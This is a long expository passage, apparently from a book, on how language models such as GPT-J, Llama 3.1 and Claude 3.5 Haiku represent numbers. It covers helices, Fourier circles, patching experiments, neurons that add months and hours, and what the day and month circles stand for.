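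For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the real activation's effect and the polynomial 37%, so a smooth size scale is clearly not enough. The helix also recovers more than the nine principal components, even though these capture more of the variation in the activations by construction. Some directions along which the activations vary little must therefore matter a lot for sums. The pattern is almost the same when the task is to subtract 23.

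For integer division, by contrast, the polynomial ties with the helix, and the circles without the line do slightly worse than both. This makes sense if size is what matters, since 15 to 19 all give the same answer and the answer rises steadily with a. But the principal components do better, at 5.24, so the activation contains something useful for division that neither the polynomial nor the helix captures.

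The multiplication task uses only even numbers, so the period-2 feature is constant and useless. All three fitted curves are within about 0.3 of each other and well below the principal components, so this row favours neither size nor residues. In the last task, where the model only has to repeat a, the helix recovers about two thirds of the effect, perhaps because the real activation also identifies the token in a way unrelated to arithmetic.

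The row for a mod 2 should be the best test of parity, but the polynomial scores 0.88 on it, against 0.98 for the real activation, despite carrying almost no trace of the alternation between even and odd. A likely reason is that the score measures how far the right answer's logit rises, so a patch that raises the logits of 0 and 1 equally would score well without favoring the right one. The difference between those two logits would be a better measure for this task. The other rows have a weaker form of the same problem, because a patch can raise the right answer's logit without making it the model's answer.

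Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and patching with it had no effect on the answers. So the helix formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything, and the ordinary fit also passes a test on numbers left out of the regression. But a full shuffle disrupts size, parity and last digits at once. A more informative control would shuffle only the tens digits, so that 17 might swap with 67 but never with 18. If a helix fitted to that order still had much of its effect, that effect would have to come from the last digit.

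Removing the helix directions from GPT-J's activations hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation, which is strong evidence that the model needs something in those directions. But this ablation removed the line and every circle together, so it also doesn't show which of them the model needs.

### What the linear term adds

Dropping the linear term lowers the score for addition only from 7.21 to 6.83, but it leaves much of the size information in place, so the small drop does not show that GPT-J hardly uses size when it adds. The inputs run from 0 to 99, and on that range the period-100 circle also carries size. The sine of period 100 alone accounts for about 61% of the variation in n. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the overlap in the activations too. The directions that the regression gives to the different components are mostly at right angles, but those of the linear term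 and the period-100 sine are not.

Results from Pythia hint at which components matter most. For each number of periods, Kantamneni and Tegmark tried every combination of the four periods, always with the linear term, and kept the one with the largest average effect. The best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100, so period 2 came last. The linear term had a smaller effect with periods 2, 5 and 10 than with 5, 10 and 100, so the period-100 circle must add something that a straight line does not. That could be the residue mod 100 or a bend in the size scale.

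The six tasks also never require the model to tell which of two numbers is greater, the ability the linear term was added to explain. In a post that accompanies the paper, Subhash Kantamneni says they included the term because it wasn't clear how a model could make this comparison from periodic features alone.

Size is harder to leave out at the equals sign, where the model has to represent the sum. Sums run up to 198, and all four circles put 17 and 117 at the same point. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for a + b describes GPT-J's state there very well, and at some layers its nine functions did better than 27 principal components. The linear term could distinguish 17 from 117, or a longer wave could, since a period of 200 was common among the neurons that write the answer. The model has to represent at least whether the sum has passed 100, and the sum's residues mod 2, 5, 10 and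 100 don't determine that.

On their account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the equals sign, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert this into logits. They call this the Clock algorithm, after the procedure in the small modular-addition networks. But they couldn't isolate its central step, the multiplication of cosines and sines, in GPT-J. The state before and after this step fits a helix, but the model could be using the Pizza algorithm or some other method to get from one to the other.

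The evidence from Llama is weaker. Patching in a helix works well on the token for a, but the helix for a + b fits considerably worse at the equals sign. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two signals together, bias it toward other ways of adding. Llama is also by far the best of the three models at these sums, so GPT-J's method may not be the standard one.

### Adding on a line

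To explain why a model would use circles for ordinary addition when a line seems simpler, Kantamneni and Tegmark simulated addition along a line fitted to GPT-J's activations, which got fewer than 20% of sums right. They fitted the line to the first 50 principal components after the first layer, then added the positions of two numbers along it. They counted a sum as correct if the result was closer to the position of the true answer than to that of any other number.

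The low score follows from the line's typical error of about 1.6. A sum involves three such errors, one for each input and one for the answer. If they are independent, they combine to about 2.7, which gives about a 14% chance of landing within half a unit of the target.

This rules out exact addition on that line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles add redundancy that corrects for imprecision, much as decimal digits are more reliable than a slide rule. That fits the view that the circles redundantly encode one number. But the simulation doesn't show that the extra precision has to come from residues. A size scale can also become more precise by bending through extra dimensions, which moves neighbouring numbers further apart.

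### Errors of ten

GPT-J's frequent errors of exactly 10 are stronger evidence for residues, because an imprecise size scale would mostly produce answers off by 1 or 2.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant evidence that GPT-J's errors of −10 come from failing to carry. In 27 + 35, the units add up to 12, and dropping the carried 1 gives 52 instead of 62. If dropped carries caused the errors, they should be concentrated in sums that require a carry, but a chi-squared test showed no significant concentration. A null result can reflect too little data, but GPT-J made at least 440 of these errors, so the test would very likely have detected a large effect.

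They suggest instead that the model builds a good helix for the sum but reads it imprecisely. GPT-J's logits across the possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high scores. The logits also usually slope downwards, favouring smaller answers, which would explain why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10.

The failed carrying explanation counts against the idea that GPT-J adds in columns, as children do at school. The circles could still represent digits, since a model could represent the last digit on a circle without a separate step for carrying. The helix account doesn't need that step, because turning the period-100 circle by the appropriate angle changes the tens digit.

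Carrying causes errors in models that write long sums one digit at a time. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and found that its digits were often off by one. They explain this with a quantity they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the hundreds column receives 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole part, 1. They propose that the model holds a noisy version of the 1.51 and rounds it down. If so, errors should cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, and they do. The activations for a given column sum also form a continuous path ordered by this potential.

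*AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that in some models, but not all, errors at the difficult carries in a long sum occur independently, like flips of a biased coin. The GPT-J result therefore shouldn't be extended beyond sums whose answer is a single token. The Qwen result is also a reason not to choose between size and digits for a whole model, because at one token Wen and colleagues find clusters for the ten digits and, within each cluster, an ordering by a continuous quantity.

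### A curve that carries a plain count

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar curve for a quantity whose last digit doesn't matter, the number of characters in the current line of text. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150.

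A linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for each count form a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of the curve's variation takes six dimensions, and in the first three it looks like a helix. When the researchers removed those six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. In another test, they took a line of text with 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, so the curve affects that decision.

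The model uses the curve to compare sizes. One attention head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with line widths slightly above it, and the head then responds strongly when the line of text is nearly full. The curvature helps because, if the counts lay on a straight line, a linear map could only stretch or shift them, and the product of two sizes would keep growing instead of peaking where they match.

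The task doesn't depend on whether the count is even or ends in 7. The early layers couldn't supply that information reliably anyway, since probes there misjudge the count by about 5 characters. So this helix-like curve represents a magnitude. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models with a number helix, the averages for character counts also lie on a helix-like curve, with two components that rotate and a third that rises almost steadily.

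### Where ripples come from

Gurnee and colleagues call the bends in such a curve ripples and show that they can arise without any periodic content. Suppose each count's activation should be similar to those of its neighbours and unrelated to those of all distant counts. This is easy with 150 dimensions, but with six, the activations of distant counts can't all be unrelated, so the curve has to fold to fit.

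The mathematics is simplest if the counts form a ring. The best approximation in a few dimensions then consists of the slowest waves around the ring. If it keeps a constant and the waves that go round once and twice, all equally strong, the similarity between two points an angle θ apart is

(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ) / 5.

This is 1 for a point and itself, −0.2 for points a quarter turn apart, and 0.2 for points on opposite sides. Opposite points are therefore more similar than points a quarter turn apart, an unintended rebound that engineers call ringing. Gurnee and colleagues also found ringing in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

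Statisticians have long known that a method of analysis can create related patterns. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) shows that data with a simple underlying order, such as legislators' votes, can produce horseshoe-shaped plots if the data only show which items are close together. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss the finding that principal component analysis produces oscillating components from smooth, shifted signals that don't oscillate. In Claude, changing the activations within the curved subspace changes the line breaks, so the curve isn't only an artefact of plotting.

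The shape of a curve is therefore a poor guide to what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues note that similar curves, shaped like the seam of a baseball, occur for hues, dates and the years of the twentieth century, even though hues and dates repeat and years don't. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that GPT-2 places recent years further apart than early ones. A good Fourier fit isn't conclusive either. Waves explain at most 10% less of the variation in Claude's character-count curve than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as any set of that many directions could.

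### Whether ripples explain the number helix

If ripples can turn a plain count into a helix, perhaps the number helix is also a plain size scale that has bent to fit. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, make this idea precise enough to test. They start from how often words occur together. If that depends only on the distance between two items, as it roughly does for months and for historical years, they prove that word embeddings consist of waves, even for a range like years that never repeats. When the association between items decays exponentially with distance, the amplitude of a wave is

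amplitude = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

where k is the wave's frequency and σ measures how quickly the association fades. They also prove that a linear probe can recover an item's position from enough of these waves. An accurate linear probe for size therefore doesn't show that the model has a separate linear component.

The formula predicts that amplitude always falls as frequency rises. For the numbers 0 to 99, with σ = 1 and a scale where the full range has length 2, the wave of period 10 should have about 10.5% of the amplitude of the wave of period 100, between 11.7% for period 11.1 and 9.5% for period 9.1. No value of σ can make period 10 stand out from both neighbours. Yet GPT-J has isolated peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, as do all the other language models that Fu and colleagues examined. The helix fit alone would not have revealed this problem, because its circles tend to get larger with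 their period, as the ripple account predicts. The evidence against ripples comes from the periods in between, which the helix leaves out.

The patching results also count against a size scale with a few ripples. A polynomial of degree nine can follow such a curve, but for addition it recovers less than half as much as the helix. The errors fit badly too, because a rippled size scale should mostly produce errors of 1 rather than 10. Ringing makes some distant numbers too similar, but a number's immediate neighbours remain the most similar.

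A statistical explanation could still work under a different assumption about text. Karkada and colleagues prove a more general result, in which each wave's amplitude depends on how strongly that wave appears in the co-occurrence pattern. If numbers that are 10 apart, such as 20, 30 and 40, often occur together, the amplitude peaks at period 10. The activations would then reflect a decimal pattern already in the text. This would explain where the small circles came from, but it would not mean that they represent size.

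The ripple account is much more plausible for the period-100 circle. GPT-J's spectrum has many strong low-frequency components, and Kantamneni and Tegmark singled out 100 partly because people count in base 10. The line and the period-100 circle could be a single bent size scale that the regression has split in two. The distances between GPT-J's activations support this. On a closed circle of period 100, the distances would shrink again for numbers more than 50 apart. In GPT-J, the average distance between two numbers keeps growing with the gap between them across the whole range from 0 to 99, though more and more slowly.

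## Trace the neurons that add numbers, months and hours

Six months after August is February. August is the eighth month, so a model could work this out by adding 6 and 8 and then converting 14 into February. If it does, one of its internal states must carry the number 14. That state also carries "February", "even" and "last digit 4", because 14 determines all three, so we can't tell by decoding which of these it represents.

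How later layers use the state can show whether it represents a number or a month. Suppose a researcher copies the state into the prompt "3 + 5 =". Later layers have used it as a number if the model then prints 14, and as a month if the model prints "February".

### Size and residues in GPT-2

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the parts of a sum by their effects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model then got 99.7% of unseen sums right.

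They converted the output of each attention and MLP part directly into scores for the number tokens. For 15 + 93, most MLPs raised the scores of numbers near 108, while the MLP in layer 33 also raised the scores of even numbers in general. A Fourier transform of the scores separates the two effects. Waves with long periods raise the scores of numbers of roughly the right size, and waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 raise the scores of numbers with the right residues.

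Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) and measured how many sums the model still got right.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

In this model, the MLPs mainly supply the size of the answer, and attention mainly supplies its residues. The mistakes fit this division. Without the long waves from the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 and 100, so it still got the last digit right. Without the short waves from attention, its errors were smaller than 6, so it still got the size roughly right. The model can therefore lose either kind of information and keep the other, which wouldn't be possible if it represented numbers only by size.

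Training on ordinary text seems to matter here. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL only on sums, starting from random weights, its scores had no peaks at the short periods. It got 94.4% right, and its errors were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% from random weights, but it reached 100% when they gave it the pre-trained model's number embeddings and kept them fixed. The embeddings also contain other features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the periodic ones.

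The filters act on what each part of the model contributes to the final scores, so they show how the model arrives at a numeral but not how it combines the two inputs. Since every answer is a numeral, its last digit always equals its residue mod 10.

### From August to 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues avoided this limitation by comparing sums with questions about months, weekdays and hours. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which month, weekday or hour comes a given time after another, up to 24 months, 14 days or 48 hours later. They also asked it to add two numbers from 1 to 100.

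The model's mistakes already make it doubtful that it rotates around a circle of months. It answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of those that went past December. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so four months after November should be no harder to find than four months after January.

To find where the model combines its inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method learns a small set of directions in the activation that carry one chosen variable, such as the starting month. It does so by swapping that part of the activation between two prompts:

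h ← h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the activation from the original prompt and h_c is the one from the other prompt. The columns of R are the learned directions, at most 16 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts R until the swap gives the answer the researchers' hypothesis predicts. For example, if the original prompt asks for two months after April and the other asks for six months after October, replacing April with October in the original computation should produce December.

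At the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month worked for 93% of new pairs, and swapping the number of months to add worked for 98%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer worked for 85% of pairs. Weekdays and hours showed the same change at the same place, with success rates between 94% and 99%. This suggests that layer 18's MLP combines the two inputs.

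The combination could still be either 14 or February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching the state for "6 + 8 =" into a month question, using only the directions they had learned for the two tasks' answers. If the state after layer 18 is a sum, later layers should turn 14 into February. The later layers did so about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. The success rate was at least 40% for weekdays and hours too.

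In the reverse patch, the researchers put the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, and the model tended to print 14. Over 60% of these patches gave either the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none made a month more likely. March can be the third month or the fifteenth, counting on from January, and the patches gave different results for the two. The state at this point therefore can't consist only of the answer's position in a twelve-month cycle, and later layers can use it as the number 14.

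Llama sometimes gets the sum right even when its answer is wrong. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, which is 6 more than 24. Llama fails on questions like this one, but the sum was right in 63% of patches from questions it got wrong. In those cases, the mistake seems to come later, when the model turns the number into a month.

Llama has a circle of months, but at the final token it appears too late to do the addition. Probes found the circle at the starting month's token in nearly every layer. At the final token, they didn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, and layer 18 had already produced the sum. The probes covered only the five directions with the most variation, so they could have missed a weaker circle, but the patching results don't depend on finding one.

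### Steering with circles learned from sums

The evidence so far shows that Llama computes a sum, but not that it uses number circles to do so. Feucht and colleagues therefore trained Fourier probes on sums alone, one pair for every period up to 150. The clearest signals were at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Longer periods also gave strong signals, but these were spread across neighbouring periods, and the researchers kept 50 and 100 because they are round numbers in base 10. The same probes showed circles of period 2, 5 and 10 when applied to questions about months, weekdays and hours.

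They then used these probes to steer the model on month questions, turning every circle to the position of a new sum. On average, the model's answers moved to the month that matched the new sum. The probes were trained without any month questions, so this is good evidence that the model uses the same directions for both tasks.

This is weaker evidence that the model uses only these circles. The researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and even then steering mostly failed on "three months after January", though it worked well on "seven months after January". Goodfire calls the resulting account compelling but incomplete. Other information in the activation, or a second copy of the inputs, may pull later layers back towards the original answer. A change this large may also disrupt the calculation.

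The weekday numbering differs between two experiments. Patching a weekday question into a sum gave a number 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say this is messy and don't claim to understand it.

The two numberings may be more similar than they appear. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and the next Monday is 12. For weekdays, the researchers steered only the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. On these circles, 0 and 10 share a position, as do 2 and 12, so steering towards 0 also steers towards 10. If later layers take the number's size from elsewhere in the activation, and that size indicates 10, both experiments assign the same numbers to the days.

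### Twenty-eight neurons

In Llama's gated MLPs, each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation h before it writes its output:

output = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d

The vectors g and u determine what the neuron reads, and d is the direction it writes in. SiLU is a smooth function that lets large positive values through and mostly suppresses negative ones. To find the neurons that produce the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's d lay within the directions they had learned for the answer. In layer 18, 28 neurons passed their threshold for sums, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Of these 28, 16 also passed the threshold for months, and 15 passed the one for weekdays. For hours, 26 neurons passed, 25 of them among the 28.

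They then switched off either these 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the MLP. The table shows how many questions the model still got right. For months, weekdays and hours, the offsets were at most one cycle.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
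| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |

These 28 neurons account for most of the MLP's contribution to addition. The model doesn't add with them alone, however, because the test that kept only these neurons in the MLP left attention and the MLPs in every other layer intact. Most of the additional mistakes in that test occurred when both numbers were large, so the threshold may have missed neurons that help with size.

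The 28 neurons fall into six clusters, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 reacts the same way to 06:00 and 16:00, and to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". Each cluster writes to the circle that has the same period. The write directions of different clusters are at right angles, so a cluster can change its own circle without moving the others.

For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use the multiplication to combine the two inputs. In one period-5 neuron, for example, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other reading responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Adding angles on a circle requires products of this kind, as in the Clock procedure of the small modular-addition networks. For ordinary sums, every neuron reads a mixture of both numbers. Distributed alignment search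 also separated those numbers poorly, and swapping one of them worked only 62% to 64% of the time. The model may have partly combined them before layer 18.

### Working out 18 + 4

For the question "It is 18:00. What time will it be in four hours?", each cluster does a separate addition. On every circle, the angle of the answer is the sum of the angles of 18 and 4, minus a full turn if necessary.

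| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Residue of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2 |

Each neuron contributes an arrow in its own fixed direction, and its activation sets the arrow's length. No single arrow points to the correct angle, but the sum of the period-5 neurons' arrows points close to 144 degrees, the position for residue 2. The other three clusters in the table also reach their positions by adding arrows.

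These four circles narrow the sum to 2, 22, 42 and so on, because all four periods divide 20. A circle with period 50 or 100 could distinguish 22 from 2, but the neurons with those periods are almost inactive for this question. Information about size must therefore come from outside these neurons, perhaps from other neurons in the same layer or from traces of the inputs. The residues matter for the answer, but they can't be the whole representation of the sum.

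The period-10 circle already determines whether a number is odd or even. To test what the period-2 circle adds, Feucht and colleagues switched off its two neurons. One responds when exactly one of the two inputs is odd, and the other when both are even. Without them, the model assigned more probability to the months on either side of the correct one.

The scoring model from the conflicting-circles test shows why. If the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20 count equally, the right number beats its neighbours by 2.93 points. The period-2 circle contributes 2 of those points, because neighbouring numbers are opposite each other on it. Without that circle, the lead over the neighbours shrinks to 0.93. The lead over numbers two steps away stays at 2.69, because they have the same parity as the right answer, so the neighbours become the closest competitors.

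The parity feature therefore helps the model choose a month, even though the question isn't about parity. This counts against the idea that the period-2 circle is a separate variable used only for parity questions, and is consistent with the view that the circles form a redundant code for one number.

### A last digit for August

The month questions also help to separate residues from digits. Neither the prompt nor the answer contains a numeral, yet the model places the sum on a circle of period 10, at the position for residue 4. The strict digit reading requires that position to stand for a digit in a written number, and there is no written number here, so residue mod 10 better describes what the feature tracks.

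A weaker version of the digit reading is still possible, in which the position stands for the last digit of the sum in decimal. The patches show that Llama can translate the state into the numeral 14, and it may already hold something like that numeral in layer 18. The last digit differs from the residue mod 10 only for negative numbers, so questions that count backwards could distinguish the two. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions with "before", and the model might solve them without forming a negative number.

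The period-20 circle gives some further support to residues, because no decimal digit has a period of 20. The position of 22 on that circle corresponds to a single residue, 2 mod 20. Describing the same position with digits requires both the last digit and whether the tens digit is even.

The periods seem to come from decimal notation. A period of 12 would work better for a system built to reason about months, yet Llama uses 10 even for months. But a feature's origin need not determine what it represents now. On a theory based on what later layers need, the feature works properly in a month question if the sum has the right residue, however numerals are written. On a strictly historical theory, the features could represent digits instead, if training kept them because they helped to predict numerals and the model only later came to use them for months.

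The tasks also show that what these neurons represent isn't specific to months. The same neurons produce 14 for 6 + 8 and for six months after August, and later layers turn that sum into the numeral 14 or the month February. The label "sum with residue 4 mod 10" describes both uses, while "fourth digit on the dial" or "February" fits at most one.

### Heuristics

Researchers who study single neurons have described the same kind of calculation without referring to circles. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J perform the four basic arithmetic operations. They argue that these models combine many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than carrying out a single algorithm.

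One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a particular remainder when divided by some number, or when the digits match a pattern. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely answer.

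About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on each operation. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, spread over 16 layers, to at least one heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons assigned to one heuristic, accuracy on the questions it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than on other questions. At every stage of training they tested, Pythia-6.9B answered almost no questions correctly when they switched off 25 neurons per layer that matched the particular question.

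They think Fourier features explain only part of how models do arithmetic, because many neurons respond to other things and because models also subtract, multiply and divide. This is a fair objection to claims that the circles explain all of arithmetic. About 45% of the most important neurons are unique to one operation, and Feucht and colleagues studied only addition.

For addition, though, the two accounts overlap a good deal. A neuron with period 10 looks like a remainder heuristic on its own, and one with a long period can look like a range heuristic. The circle account adds a relation between the neurons. The period-5 neurons write in directions that add up to the correct angle, and this predicts their combined effect for every sum, which an unordered collection of rules doesn't do.

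Gaps in the rules favor the heuristic account. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to most, but not all, of the questions their rule should cover, which would be surprising if later layers simply added clean waves. They also found that questions the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. This suggests that the errors come more from combining the neurons imprecisely than from missing a rule, which is compatible with both accounts.

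Range neurons carry information about size, and remainder neurons carry residues, so the heuristics don't support a single reading of every number feature. Later layers would use both kinds of information even without a common algorithm.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path uses the numbers' approximate sizes to produce an estimate near 92. A parallel path uses their last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

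When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The traces show no such procedure, so a model's own explanation is poor evidence of what its features represent.

The last-digit path contains what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features. One of them responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It also responds in text with no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helps to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. As in the August case, the 9 used in the calculation doesn't come from the text, so the model has to recall when the journal began.

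A lookup table suggests that digits are treated as separate symbols, while the neurons in Llama suggest that numbers are represented as positions on a circle. Part of this difference may come from the method. The traces describe a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, trained it to imitate Claude's MLPs with more interpretable features, few of which are active at once. A separate feature for each pair of digits fits that constraint better than a few waves that are active for almost every number, so the replacement model could represent a circle in Claude as a lookup table.

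Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the traces capture only a small part of the mechanism. Their interventions on Claude itself are stronger evidence. In the *Polymer* citation, they replaced the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with one for two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if 9 + 9 gives a last digit of 8 and the rest of the year stays the same.

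### Setting the circles against each other

The *Polymer* experiment comes closest to putting parts of a number representation in conflict, but a rough size near 1995 and a last digit of 8 are compatible, since 1998 has both. Separate variables for size and last digit would produce this result, but so would a code in which later layers select the number that best fits all the evidence. Levy and Geva's experiments have the same limitation, because changing one digit of a number gives another valid number.

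The conflicting-circles test would separate the two readings, but no published experiment seems to have deliberately set the number circles to contradictory values. Feucht and colleagues always steered every circle towards the same number, and switching off the parity neurons removes a circle without making it disagree with the others.

One of their ablations does create a conflict, though they didn't design it to. Flipping the sign of a neuron's activation makes its arrow point the opposite way, so flipping all 28 turns each cluster's contribution by half a circle. On the period-10 circle, half a turn changes the last digit by 5. On the period-20 circle, it changes the number by 10, which leaves the last digit the same. On the period-5 circle, it lands halfway between two residues. For a sum of 22, the period-10 neurons would then point to a number ending in 7, while the period-20 neurons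 would point to 12, which ends in 2.

Accuracy on sums fell to 3%, so later layers clearly depend on these signals. The wrong answers would be more informative than the fall in accuracy. If most were off by 5, later layers would be relying more on the period-10 circle, and if most were off by 10, more on the period-20 circle. Even then, the experiment would need a second question about the same altered state, such as whether the number is odd.

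### When a search finds an unused variable

Much of the evidence from Llama depends on distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that fit the researchers' hypothesis. A flexible enough search can succeed even if the model doesn't use the variable they propose. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a search with no limits on how it rearranges a network's activations can match any network to any algorithm for the task the network solves.

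The main assumptions are that different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. The search can then relabel every activation so that swapping one part of the labels always leads to an activation with the desired output. The swap appears to change a variable inside the network, but it works because of how the search chose the labels.

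Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice as well as in theory. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The variable was the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear search, swapping this variable worked in 100% of tests on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The tests used new sentences, so held-out examples alone didn't expose the problem. The search failed when the test sentences also used new names.

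Feucht and colleagues used a much more restricted search, which can only pick out a small flat subspace of the activation. In the tests by Sutter and colleagues, such linear searches followed the model's ability much more closely during training. They still sometimes scored higher than the model, so the restriction reduces the risk without removing it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no case where a pre-trained language model stores a variable it uses in a non-linear form. Number circles need not be such a case, because a circle lies in a flat plane that a linear search can find.

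The search in Llama can also fail, as it did for the two inputs of ordinary sums. Running it on a copy of Llama with random weights would show more directly how much the search turns up even when the model has learned nothing.

The best evidence that the model uses the variable comes from results the search wasn't trained to produce. Feucht and colleagues learned the directions for months and for sums separately, and patches between the two tasks worked without any training on them. Fourier probes built from sums alone could also steer answers to month questions. Switching off 28 neurons harmed addition in all four tasks, including when the researchers reworded the questions. An unused variable could pass the original swap test, but it's hard to see how it could also explain all of these results.

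## Decide what the circles for days and months stand for

Llama adds months and weekdays as ordinary numbers, so it doesn't use its circles of month and weekday names for the addition. The circles could still represent something else, and at least five interpretations fit them.

| Reading | What the position of Thursday stands for | What the reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous time | A point in a weekly cycle | Late Thursday lies between Thursday and Friday |
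| Residue | 3 mod 7, if Monday is 0 | Only seven positions have a meaning, and one step round the ring acts as adding 1 |
| Index number | Fourth in a list | Sunday is far from Monday |
| Separate names | "Thursday" and nothing more | The order of the days makes no difference to later layers |
| Similarity of use | How people use the word | The ring follows from which words occur together in text |

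The index reading fits the rings worst. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama 3.1 8B, including between Sunday and Monday, so the ring closes. In a list that starts with Monday, Sunday would be the farthest day from Monday. The model may still represent the day as a number elsewhere, as it does in the state that holds the sum.

### How the rings turned up

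Two directions are enough to span a circle, but a sparse autoencoder that learned only those two would need both for almost every day, and its training penalises using several directions at once. It therefore tends to learn many similar directions that point to different parts of the circle. Engels and colleagues used this tendency to search for circles in GPT-2. They sorted the autoencoder's directions into 1,000 clusters by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and examined the resulting points two dimensions at a time.

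They also tested whether each cluster was one two-dimensional feature or two simpler ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. For the first case, they measured how much information one axis gives about the other and used the rotation that gave the lowest value. For the second, they looked for the line with the largest share of points in a narrow band around it. The weekday cluster ranked 9th of the 1,000 and the month cluster 28th.

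Seven separate points at the corners of a regular heptagon would also pass this test, because a straight line can go through at most two of them, and knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other. The test therefore shows that the weekday feature needs two dimensions, but not that anything lies between the days.

The rings of days and months are also less round than they look in two dimensions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, by Alexander Modell and colleagues, plots the same kind of data from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, where both rings bend up and down as they go round.

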